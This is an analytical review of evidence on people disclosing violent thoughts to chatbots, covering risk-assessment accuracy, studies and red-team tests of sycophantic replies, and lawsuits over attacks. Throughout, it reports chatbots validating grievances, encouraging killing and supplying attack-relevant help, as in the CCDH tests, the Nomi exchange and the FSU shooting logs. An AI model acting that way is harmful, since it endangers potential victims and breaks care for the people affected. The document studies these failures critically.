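Professionals mostly use structured judgement, in which the assessor works through a fixed list of factors and then decides. The best-studied tool of this kind, the HCR-20, includes an item on violent thoughts and fantasies. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies covering 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals.

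The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a patient who later committed a violent offence than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pooled results for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, with the older version of the HCR-20 at 0.69. An AUC of 0.69 is useful, but it means the tool scores the wrong patient higher about three times in ten.

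Only nine studies reported how often a warning about violence was right, and their figures ranged from 30% to 74%. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, a hostile critique, argues that such tools produce many more false alarms than correct warnings, which fits the bottom of that range better than the top. It also notes that the only randomised trial of a structured tool found no reduction in violence. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, so the tools may perform worse than reported.

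Tools for assessing the risk of ideological violence have been tested less rigorously. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies, none of which assessed people and then tracked what they did. The TRAP-18 did well at sorting past cases, but their outcomes were already known. The reviewers still consider these tools useful as checklists of what to ask about.

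This is close to the best a company reading chats could expect. Hospital assessors have files and interviews to work from, and around 12% of discharged patients are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years. Attacks are far rarer among ordinary chatbot users, so a larger share of alarms would be false. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* points out that researchers have tested risk assessment tools mainly on offenders and forensic patients, and much less on the general public.

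### Six messages

A novelist asks how her character could poison a husband without the doctor noticing. This is fantasy in the service of her work, but it may be more than that if the husband in the book shares his name, pills or habits with a real one. A creative purpose doesn't rule out real violence. The man who killed nine people in a bar district in August 2019 had been singing sexually violent lyrics in a band whose other members took them as a joke.

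A man might write that his ex-girlfriend is seeing someone and that he could kill her. In Buss's study, 54% of men who had thought of killing a partner traced the thought to her ending the relationship, so his message may express only anger and fantasy. His past actions would show whether it is more than that. If he has hit her, followed her or waited outside her flat, he poses a threat, however mildly he writes. One attacker in the Secret Service study had drawn maps of his ex-wife's route to work.

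A father writes that every time he picks up a kitchen knife he sees himself stabbing his baby, and he can't make it stop. He has violent ideation but appears to have no intent. He hasn't said how he reacts to these thoughts. If they horrify him and he hides the knives, that would suggest the unwanted thoughts typical of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and treating him as a killer would confirm his worst fear. If he heard a voice ordering him to stab the baby, or had begun to think it right, the situation would be different and urgent.

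If a teenager's character shoots his way through a school in a role-play, it is worth asking the teenager, out of character, whether the school and classmates are real and whether there is a gun at home. The answer will usually be no, but many young attackers gave warnings, and *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that such warnings, known as leakage, can take the form of a joke.

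A question about how the Columbine killers got their guns into the school could come from someone planning an attack, or from a student, journalist or worried parent. Thirteen of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had researched earlier attacks. What matters is the user's purpose, which later questions tend to reveal. Admiration for the killers, or interest in what they got wrong, would be a bad sign. A 14-year-old who took a machete and a hatchet to school told police he was going to "do Columbine better", and some months later he shot a child dead outside his old elementary school.

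A man tells a companion chatbot that his new rifle arrived today and that he feels calm for the first time in months. He has made no threat and named nobody. He may hunt, and the calm may have nothing to do with the rifle. The chatbot needs to find out why he bought it, and should ask about suicide first. If he has also been giving away his belongings, he or other people may be in danger.

### Whether telling a chatbot is leakage

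The usual definition of leakage requires a third party, and it is doubtful that software counts as one. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of warning signs before such killings, uses a wider term, leaking, for any behaviour that reveals an interest in an offence. It also requires that people who might disapprove can observe the behaviour while there is still time to step in. Chail's messages hardly met this condition, because Sarai's replies were approving and, so far as the court heard, nobody at Luka was reading the messages. The same messages would meet it on a service with working human review, so whether a disclosure counts as leaking depends on staffing arrangements that the user knows nothing about.

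The diary may be the closest older parallel to a chat log. Forty of the attackers the Secret Service studied left journals, videos or notes that nobody else had seen before the attack, and the study counts these separately from what attackers communicated to others. A chat log is private in the way a diary is, but the chatbot answers the user, as a friend would.

People may also have different motives for telling a chatbot than for telling a person. Someone who tells a colleague may want help, or may want to frighten or impress him. Someone who believes that no human is listening cannot expect any of these reactions from a person. Their words could be more sincere because they have no audience to perform for, or less sincere because they expect no consequences. Either way, the leakage percentages do not apply to chatbots.

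Some attackers consider who might see what they do online. One in the Secret Service study had looked up whether anyone monitors Google searches. The Pittsburgh gunman posted hateful messages for months but did not explicitly state his intent online until about a minute before he entered the synagogue. Users like these would probably be careful with a chatbot if they knew staff might read their messages, but others, like Chail, might tell it things they tell nobody else.

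A friend who hears of a planned attack may not report it. Silver and colleagues found that no bystander had reported leakage to the police, but their sample contains only attacks that went ahead. In the Secret Service's earlier research on school attacks that never happened, 82% of the plots were discovered because someone who had learned of worrying communications spoke up. If a user confides in a companion chatbot instead of a classmate, that chance of discovery is lost unless someone at the company reads the conversation.

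## How a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a violent idea

A classmate who hears about a planned attack may argue against it, even if he never reports it, but a companion chatbot is more likely to go along with what the user says. Many researchers fear that its replies can strengthen a violent idea or the user's resolve to act on it. This effect is usually called reinforcement, but it is unrelated to reinforcement learning, the training method. There is good evidence that chatbots often agree when they should object, but much less evidence about how their agreement affects users.

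### From a pleasing reply to a stronger resolve

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes the risk as a loop in which a user brings a grievance to the chatbot, the chatbot affirms it, and the user comes back with a firmer version, while nobody else is there to disagree. The study, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that works on extremism, treats the Windsor Castle case as a prime example, although Chail had bought his crossbow before he opened the app.

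The loop starts with training, which rewards replies that people like. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT was ten times more likely to affirm what a user proposed than to criticise it. Much of that agreement was probably deserved, since most of what people propose is reasonable. But OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over concerns that its agreeableness was validating negative emotions and reinforcing harmful beliefs.

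A companion chatbot's persona adds loyalty to this tendency to agree. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who report that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. One attraction of both chatbots was their "inexhaustible tolerance", but such tolerance is a poor response to a user who describes planning a stabbing.

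Memory could then carry a grievance from one conversation to the next. This is mostly an inference from how the products work. The closest measurement comes from Chu and colleagues, who analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Over four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within the user, it also pushed back less, but it set a boundary or suggested outside help more often. Every participant had the memory feature, so these changes could have come from something else, such as what people chose to discuss in later weeks.

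Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation goes on. In ISD's tests, the average risk score of mainstream chatbots' replies rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, in conversations of at most ten prompts. The rise was small, and a score of 2 means low risk. Some of the rise may reflect harder questions, because the testers pressed a chatbot further once it had validated something harmful.

The user also hears little disagreement from the app. Juneja and Lomidze classed 90.9% of Replika's replies to their simulated users as supporting or mirroring what the user had said, and 1.4% as refusing or setting a boundary. Real users will hear varying amounts of disagreement from family or colleagues, but Chail probably heard none, because he hid his plan from nearly everyone else.

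The last step, from agreement to stronger resolve, has the least evidence. Chu and colleagues point to older psychological research suggesting that dwelling on distress increases it and that repeated validation hardens beliefs. Moore and colleagues cite two newer papers that are more directly relevant. Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that sycophantic AI makes people's intentions less prosocial and promotes dependence. Chandra and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion.

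A chatbot's agreement could strengthen a user's false belief if he mistakes it for evidence. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that his manager is plotting against him. He treats each agreeing reply as an honest opinion, three times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. One such reply raises his estimate to 50%, a second to 75% and a third to 90%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies were not evidence, and his estimate should have stayed at 25%. This doesn't explain how someone who holds such a belief comes to prepare for violence.

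### What chatbots replied to real users

The best evidence from real conversations comes from Moore and colleagues. They obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most were with ChatGPT running GPT-4o rather than a companion app, but all 19 users had expressed friendship or love toward the chatbot.

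The participants came through an online survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. One person supplied almost a third of the messages. The results describe conversations that had already gone badly, so they can't show how often ChatGPT encourages violence among users in general.

The researchers had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the messages for 28 features because there were too many to read by hand. It flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts. This label covered threats, plans and wishes to hurt someone physically, including spanking a child, but not fiction or role-play. Two of the researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82, or about one in 4,800 messages in the logs. Only two of the 19 users had sent more than four such messages, so very few people may have sent most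 of the 82.

Moore and colleagues report in a figure that after these messages the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%. Their introduction also gives a third for encouragement, but in the text of their results they write that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases. The 17% is probably a mistake, since the rate for discouraging violence rounds to the same number. No correction seems to have appeared. The figure of a third is better supported, but still uncertain.

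The researchers looked for an encouraging message anywhere in a short run of messages after the disclosure, so the one-third figure is not the share of immediate replies that were encouraging. The chatbot could therefore both encourage and discourage violence after the same disclosure. If a user sent several violent messages in a row, one encouraging reply could count more than once.

The labels on the chatbot's replies are a bigger problem, because the researchers checked only small samples of them. Human raters reviewed ten messages that Gemini had marked as encouraging violence and ten that it had marked as discouraging it, and agreed with three labels in each group. One of the messages marked as discouraging violence was a plea to put down a knife, apparently to a user who might have hurt himself. Across all 28 labels, agreement between Gemini and the raters was moderate, with a Cohen's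 kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Gemini may have done better on replies that came straight after a violent message, but the researchers don't report checking those separately.

Some replies were clearly dangerous. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first. It told him to "do it with her beside you" if he still wanted to burn them after that.

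The chatbots handled suicidal messages much better than violent ones. They discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of suicidal messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the gap in discouragement, because raters confirmed seven of the ten messages marked as discouraging self-harm but only three of the ten marked as discouraging violence. Developers had probably prepared these models far better for users at risk of self-harm than for those who might hurt someone else.

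### Tests with invented users

Researchers can avoid a self-selected sample by inventing the users. Juneja and Lomidze had a language model play nine people at risk, while ISD's analysts typed their own messages as people at three stages of radicalisation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated suicidal users. Their study compares companion apps with general assistants under the same conditions, but it does not cover violence against others.

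| Test | Invented users | What the researchers counted | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and Lomidze | People with mental health problems, and one "incel" | Replies judged harmful | Replika 15.2%, Character.AI 35.7% | Not tested |
| Dukić and colleagues | People drawn to extremism, some of them wanting to act | Replies that mainly validated the user's claims without challenge | Nomi 48.9%, Replika 42.5%, Character.AI 20.6% | ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok 3.3–7.2%, Meta AI 19.4%, Gemini 23.9% |
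| Liao and colleagues | People thinking about or planning suicide | Harmful behaviours per 20-turn conversation | 15.1 on average | 5.0 on average |

Companion apps did worse on average, but the results for individual products vary widely. Character.AI did worse than Replika in one test and much better in another, where it also did slightly better than Gemini. Grok intervened against extremist claims about as often as Claude in ISD's test, yet Liao and colleagues placed a later version of Grok in their most harmful group, alongside the companion apps. How a chatbot responds to one kind of user doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to another.

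The testers' choices also affected the results. ISD set up its companions as "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal" friends, which more or less invites agreement. Many real users presumably choose similar traits, but a more argumentative companion might reply differently.

In ISD's test, outright encouragement made up no more than 5% of any mainstream chatbot's replies, and ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI gave none. Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network with far-right users, encouraged or escalated in 75.6% of its replies. More often, the mainstream chatbots failed by leaving a hateful claim unchallenged. They also became no more careful when the invented user moved from curiosity about an extremist idea to wanting to act on it. Liao and colleagues found that companion apps glorified suicide, moved the user closer to it or supplied methods much more often when the user had a plan than when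 the user was only thinking about it.

In the Replika study, the 31.2% rate of harmful replies to violent fantasies amounts to about five replies out of 16, all to one simulated incel, a man who blames women for his lack of a partner. Across all his conversations, 7.5% of replies were harmful, about the same as for the users with anxiety and far below the 26.6% for those with eating disorders.

In the published example of a harmful reply in the violent-fantasy scenario, Replika endorses a grievance, not an attack. The user says that women always leave men like him behind, and Replika replies that he seems to have found "a sense of certainty in this idea". In another scenario, which comes closer to real danger, the same user wants help finding men online to "start planning something to make people notice us", and Replika asks how they can work together on it. Yet when he becomes sexually threatening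 towards Replika itself, it objects without dropping its persona, telling him that it is scared and asking him to stop.

Chu and colleagues partly tested this in real conversations, though they studied distress and strongly held beliefs, not violence. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to reply in a particular way to each kind of disclosure. When users expressed a strong belief, GPT-4.1 was about 7 percentage points less likely than Character.AI to push back, set a boundary or refer them elsewhere. The researchers found no clear difference in how often GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika agreed with such a belief, so being a companion app does not in itself seem to make a chatbot more agreeable.

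In the best-known test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN and posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks such as school shootings and synagogue bombings. In late 2025, they tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, including Replika and Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses.

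Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus to users interested in school violence. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

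CCDH mainly measured practical help rather than reinforcement. A campus map, for example, makes an attack easier but does not necessarily make the attacker more determined. More relevant here, Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, once suggesting that the user "use a gun" on a health insurance executive. With about 70 responses per chatbot, that would be roughly one in ten. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test is good evidence that a teenager could receive such replies in late 2025, but weaker evidence of how often teenagers do.

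### Reasons to doubt that agreement does much harm

A simulated user can't be influenced the way a real one can. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play their users partly because it stayed in character without safety interruptions. A second program scored how well each line fitted the character and scenario, and had about a quarter rewritten. A user built this way can hardly calm down, change the subject or admit that he was only angry. The test therefore shows how Replika replies to someone who keeps going, but not whether its replies make people more likely to do so.

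Validating a feeling is different from endorsing an act. "Of course you're furious with her" may be sensible to say to a man who has just lost his job, even if he has also said he wants to hurt his manager. In ISD's data, emotional validation accompanied 38.8% of the replies that offered counterarguments and only 4.3% of those that encouraged or escalated. ChatGPT was among the chatbots that validated feelings most often, and it never encouraged harm. By Juneja and Lomidze's figures, about 85% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmless.

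A chatbot's challenges to a user can be hard to separate from its agreement with him. ISD's coders found 40 replies that challenged the user and offered resources but also validated some of his claims. A user looking for permission may notice only the validation.

Moore and colleagues note that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of harming others, and that understanding the feelings behind those thoughts can help. But they say that indulging the fantasy itself may do no good and could make things worse. This distinction comes from clinical work, where a therapist can steer the conversation. Nobody knows how often a companion chatbot would manage to do the same.

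A user's violent intention could also lead to the chatbot's agreement. Someone who has already decided to attack may look for a tolerant chatbot, steer it towards approval and ignore its objections. His log would then contain a lot of agreement that had no effect on his decision. Moore and colleagues say that their work shows correlations, and several of them are separately studying whether the user or the chatbot tends to drive a delusion.

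These objections weaken the claim that a chatbot's agreement causes violence, but they don't justify the worst replies. A company can decide without a causal study that its chatbot should not praise a plan to kill someone, though it would need such a study to know whether removing the praise prevents attacks or whether ordinary sympathy does any harm.

### What a causal study would need

The cleanest test would randomly assign users to chatbots that differ only in how much they agree. No ethics board would let researchers encourage people who intend to kill, but researchers could study milder grievances by recruiting people who are angry with a particular person and screening out anyone who seemed dangerous. One chatbot would only acknowledge the anger, a second would also take the user's side, and a third would acknowledge the anger but argue against revenge. A fourth group would write in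 a diary, to show whether a chatbot has any effect beyond that of putting the grievance into words.

Researchers would measure anger, the wish for revenge and willingness to make peace before the conversations, just afterwards and some weeks later. They would run the same chatbots with and without memory, in short and long conversations, to test the steps that are now mostly guesswork. Trials of this general kind are feasible. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders compared with a waiting list.

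A trial that counted actual attacks would be impractical because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 users who disclosed violent thoughts attacked someone within a year, and that an agreeable chatbot doubled the rate. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 235,000 such users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could instead study changes to real products. If a company gave a less agreeable model to some users before others, researchers could compare the two groups. They would need evidence from outside the chats, because a user whose chatbot objects may stop mentioning violence without giving up the idea. They would also need to know which model each user had, which is harder on an app like Replika that lets users return to an older one.

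Researchers could also compare the chat logs of people who attacked someone with those of people who made similar disclosures but never did. The people coding the chatbot's replies should not know which users became attackers, since a remark looks more sinister once the coder knows a killing followed. Only the companies hold enough logs for this. Moore and colleagues want the companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline conversations that ended without reported harm.

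## Whether the chatbot caused, encouraged or only heard the plan in later cases

Until companies share such records, most of what the public knows about real attacks comes from lawsuits, prosecutors' files and reporters. People describing these cases often claim that a chatbot "drove" or "helped" someone to violence, which blurs three roles. A chatbot may introduce the idea of violence, encourage or equip a user who already has it, or only be told about it.

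Causing, encouraging and only hearing a plan each have their own counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, a man might tell his companion chatbot that he is going to stab his former manager.

| Role | What to change in imagination | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Originating | He never opened the app | Would he still have thought of stabbing her? |
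| Encouraging | He has the idea, but the chatbot objects to it | Would he have been less likely to act, or have acted later? |
| Equipping | He has the idea, but the chatbot refuses his practical questions | Could he easily have found the answers elsewhere? |
| Merely receiving | He writes the same words in a diary | Would he have done exactly the same thing? |

Even when a chatbot only received a plan, the company may have had a chance to stop it if someone there could have read the message. Whether the company had that chance depends on its safeguards, and doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies made the user more dangerous.

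A chat log can show who mentioned killing first, but the user may have been thinking about it for weeks before it came up in the chat. Good statistics would not show whether the chatbot caused a particular attack either. Suppose that 2% of a group of users would attack someone without a chatbot and 3% do so with one, and that the chatbot never talks anyone out of it. A third of the attacks would then be due to the chatbot, but nobody could tell which ones from the statistics. For any one attacker, the best guess would still be that he would have attacked anyway.

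### Two cases from companion apps

In December 2024 a Texas mother known as A.F. sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on behalf of her autistic son J.F., then 17. She described the case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F.* (2025) and attached the complaint. J.F. downloaded the app around April 2023, when he was 15, without telling his parents. By their account he had never been violent before. Over the next few months he lost twenty pounds, stopped wanting to leave the house and flew into rages, particularly about limits on his screen time. When A.F. took his phone that October, he punched, kicked and bit her. She found the app in early November.

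In the messages she recovered, the characters amplified J.F.'s complaints about his parents. When he called them overprotective "to a degree", a character replied that they were "way too protective". A character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish kept telling him to "just do something about it", and another brought up children who kill their parents.

Accounts differ on how strongly that last message endorsed killing. A.F.'s lawyers wrote that the chatbot had called murder a "reasonable response" to the screen limits, and the BBC's *Chatbot 'encouraged teen to kill parents over screen time limit'* repeated the phrase as their claim. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) describes the chatbot as sympathising with children who murder their parents. Expressing such sympathy to an angry boy is alarming, but it does not amount to advising him to kill.

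The complaint quotes no message in which J.F. said he wanted to kill anyone, so a character may have raised the idea first. The complaint is clearer about who first raised self-harm, alleging that a character described it to J.F. before he had asked about it. One character made him promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline, but another talked him out of showing his parents his injuries. A.F. had only a fraction of the chats, and the company held the rest.

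It is much less clear that the messages caused the assault. J.F. attacked his mother when she took his phone, and he had pushed her when she took it in September. A boy who depended on a game might have reacted the same way. His violence began after he started using the app, but he was also a teenager who had struggled at school and whose parents were tightening the rules. The messages are better described as encouraging a grievance than as encouraging a plan, since nobody alleges that J.F. had a plan.

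Character.AI responded in court with largely procedural arguments. By A.F.'s account, the company argued that J.F. had accepted a contract at 15 that required private arbitration and capped its liability at $100. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits, according to Fortune (2026), which mistakenly calls the company Companion.AI. If A.F.'s suit was one of them, no court will decide how the messages affected J.F.

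The Australian case was a test, and nobody was in danger. Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from Victoria, posed as a teenage boy and recorded his conversation with a Nomi companion. He told it that he sometimes hated his father, and its response was violent and specific, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025). Fijivillage's copy of the original Australian report quotes the response in its headline, *'We should kill him'*. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, has seen the whole transcript, so this exchange is better corroborated than most.

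The companion supplied the idea of killing if McCarthy had expressed only hatred, but encouraged him if he had already said that he wanted his father dead. Nomi's users also write much of a companion's persona, so his settings may have contributed. Either way, the recording shows that the product could urge a supposed child to kill a parent, though not what a real child would have done. RNZ's summary includes no reply from Nomi's maker, Glimpse.AI.

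### Three lawsuits that allege delusion

The next three cases involve general assistants that the users had come to treat as confidants. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that officials ruled the deaths a homicide and a suicide.

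Soelberg had talked to ChatGPT for months about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him. He came to believe that he had made the chatbot conscious and that he had a "divine mission", according to Carrier Management (2025). Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

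Soelberg's estate filed a second suit later that month. In Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers argue that ChatGPT "encouraged and convinced" him to kill Adams. This goes further than the claim by Adams's estate that ChatGPT intensified a delusion he already had, because convincing him to kill could mean giving him the idea.

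The press accounts of the two filings quote no message in which Soelberg told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt his mother. ChatGPT may therefore have encouraged the beliefs that made her seem dangerous to him without learning of a plan. If it had disputed his fears, he might have calmed down, or he might have decided that it was part of the conspiracy and stopped using it. OpenAI said it would review the filings.

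Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, killed himself in 2025 after about two months of conversation with Google's Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). According to the suit, Jonathan drove there and gave up when a truck he expected did not arrive. He died a few days later, and the accounts report no injury to anyone else.

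According to the complaint, as quoted in the Miami Herald, Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was sentient, that they were in love and that he had been chosen to free it. Google has described the exchanges as fantasy role-play. A spokesperson also said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

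If Joel Gavalas is right, this is the case where a chatbot most likely originated a violent plan, because the mission's purpose was to free the chatbot. But people who lose touch with reality often build delusions from whatever is around them, so Jonathan might have become just as ill without Gemini and found a different mission. The log could show whether he asked for a story, who first proposed going to the airport, and whether the story continued after Gemini's reminders that it was an AI. The hotline referrals count in Google's favour on the suicide, but they would have done little to protect strangers at the airport.

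James Gates, of North Carolina, filed the newest and least tested suit in November 2026, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had survived an alleged attempt on his life the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then produced a "personalized plan" to kill him.

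Gates therefore alleges that the chatbot both encouraged and equipped his wife. His account is one side of a broken marriage, and he has an obvious interest in calling her complaints delusions. The chatbot had only her side. Sympathy with her would have been reasonable if the complaints were true, but a plan to kill him would have been indefensible either way. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. The ban suggests that the company found a breach of its rules, but it doesn't confirm what Gates alleges about the chatbot's replies.

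### The Florida State University shooting

The fullest public record of a user's messages comes from Florida. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six others, depending on the report. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student. He has pleaded not guilty (CBS News, *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*), and the court has postponed his trial until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

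Prosecutors gave more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT to the Florida Phoenix, a news site, and Orlando Weekly republished its account. The messages begin in March 2024. Ikner asked about homework, haircuts and his weight, and had ChatGPT draft messages to women. For more than a year, he also disclosed suicidal thoughts, and he called himself an "incel". Nearly a year before the shooting, he asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had been right.

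The night before the shooting, the Florida State University suspect wrote that God had given up on him. WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) quotes transcripts in which he asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and ChatGPT tried to console him. On the morning of 17 April, about two hours before the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. ChatGPT described a lockdown, news coverage and condolences from the president.

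That morning he also asked ChatGPT how many victims it takes to get national coverage and when the student union was busiest, along with several questions about guns. ChatGPT answered them, and at one point asked what he planned to use a gun for, so that it could recommend a suitable one rather than to assess whether he was a threat. He sent his last question three minutes before the shooting began.

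In the exchanges Orlando Weekly quotes, the user never states an intention to shoot anyone, and ChatGPT never suggests, praises or urges an attack. The record supports the view that ChatGPT equipped the user with information, and the dispute is over whether its answers made any difference. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT gave information available across public sources and did not encourage harm, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

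That point is fair for most of the answers, which a search engine would have given him within minutes. It is weaker for the questions he asked just before the attack, when he had little time to look elsewhere. An answer can also help an attacker by saving him effort or calming him, even if its facts are public.

Chabba's family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the gunman and ChatGPT "planned this shooting together". OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A curious student could have asked any one of the gunman's questions, but it is harder to believe that one would have asked all of them on the same morning, after a year of despair. The family's case depends largely on whether ChatGPT should have connected those questions.

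A court in Wales has already convicted Tristan Roberts, 18, of murdering his mother and sentenced him to life imprisonment. He had consulted a chatbot. OECD's *Teenager Uses AI Chatbot to Plan and Execute Mother's Murder in Wales* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the chatbot refused at first and then gave him advice. If so, he already had the plan and kept asking after the refusal, which again suggests that the chatbot equipped him. His conviction does not establish that he needed the advice.

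### What came first, and who else was there

| Case | Who was harmed | What seems to have come first | Other people in the user's life | The chatbot's likeliest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Character.AI | J.F. and his mother | Grievance over screen time | Schooled at home; withdrew from family and church | Encouraged the grievance; may have originated the idea of killing |
| Australia, Nomi | Nobody | Invented grievance | Not applicable | Encouraged or originated, in a test |
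| Connecticut, ChatGPT | Adams and Soelberg, who both died | Fear of being watched | Lived with his mother | Encouraged the delusion, as alleged |
| Florida, Gemini | Gavalas, who died | Disputed: role-play or delusion | Unclear | Originated the mission, as alleged |
| North Carolina, ChatGPT | Gates, who survived | Marital grievance, allegedly delusional | Estranged from her husband | Encouraged and equipped, as alleged |
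| Florida State University, ChatGPT | Two people killed, others wounded | Grievance and despair | Student in contact with women he felt rejected by | Equipped |

Delusion is central to three of the lawsuits, but it does not explain the Florida State messages, which read more like the grievances and despair common among other mass attackers. Role-play matters most in the Gavalas case, because Google relies on it as an explanation. A user can start a game and later come to believe it is real, so evidence that role-play came first would not rule out delusion.

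Most of these users had other people around them. J.F. lived with parents and siblings, Soelberg lived with the woman he killed, and Ikner was on a busy campus. But several of them seem to have had no one who knew what they were telling the chatbot. J.F.'s mother did know, and she took the app away.

The direction of cause is uncertain here too. A.F. blames the characters for turning J.F. against his family and church, but depression can also make a teenager withdraw, which leaves more time for an app. His parents saw the withdrawal begin shortly after he downloaded the app, which supports A.F.'s view. However, they didn't know about the app at the time and worked out the order of events later.

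### Why court cases can't show how often this happens

In November 2026, the headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* called the Gates case the tenth homicide in less than two years that ChatGPT had been accused of abetting, although Gates survived. Ten is the number of accusations. Researchers can't turn it into a rate because they don't know how many of the accusations are true, how many similar cases have gone unnoticed, or how many users have told ChatGPT about violent thoughts.

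Some attackers will have used a chatbot because so many people do. In Pew's 2026 survey, 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT. If attackers were no different, the same share of them would have used it even if no chatbot had ever influenced anyone. Many of them would have discussed their anger or looked up something relevant to the crime, so their logs would look incriminating afterwards.

Other cases never come to light. A.F. did not notice Character.AI when she searched her son's phone in September 2023, and found it in November only because he had tried to persuade a younger sibling to download it. He has since changed his iPad passcode, so she does not know what is on it. A family also needs a lawyer willing to take the case, and lawyers have more reason to sue Google or OpenAI than the maker of a companion app with seven employees. Small apps may therefore be involved in a larger share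 of attacks than of lawsuits.

As in the Windsor Castle case, the public sees only a selection of the messages. Lawyers for the family quote the worst replies, and the company points to the hotline numbers. The Florida record is more useful than the complaints, partly because reporters could also read the ordinary conversations.

Cases in which a chatbot helped to prevent violence are even harder to find. If a man writes that he will stab his manager, gets a sensible reply and doesn't attack, the manager and the police never learn of the threat, and the company can't tell whether he would have carried it out. Chail's claim that a chatbot's words made him give up is public only because he had already entered the castle grounds with a crossbow.

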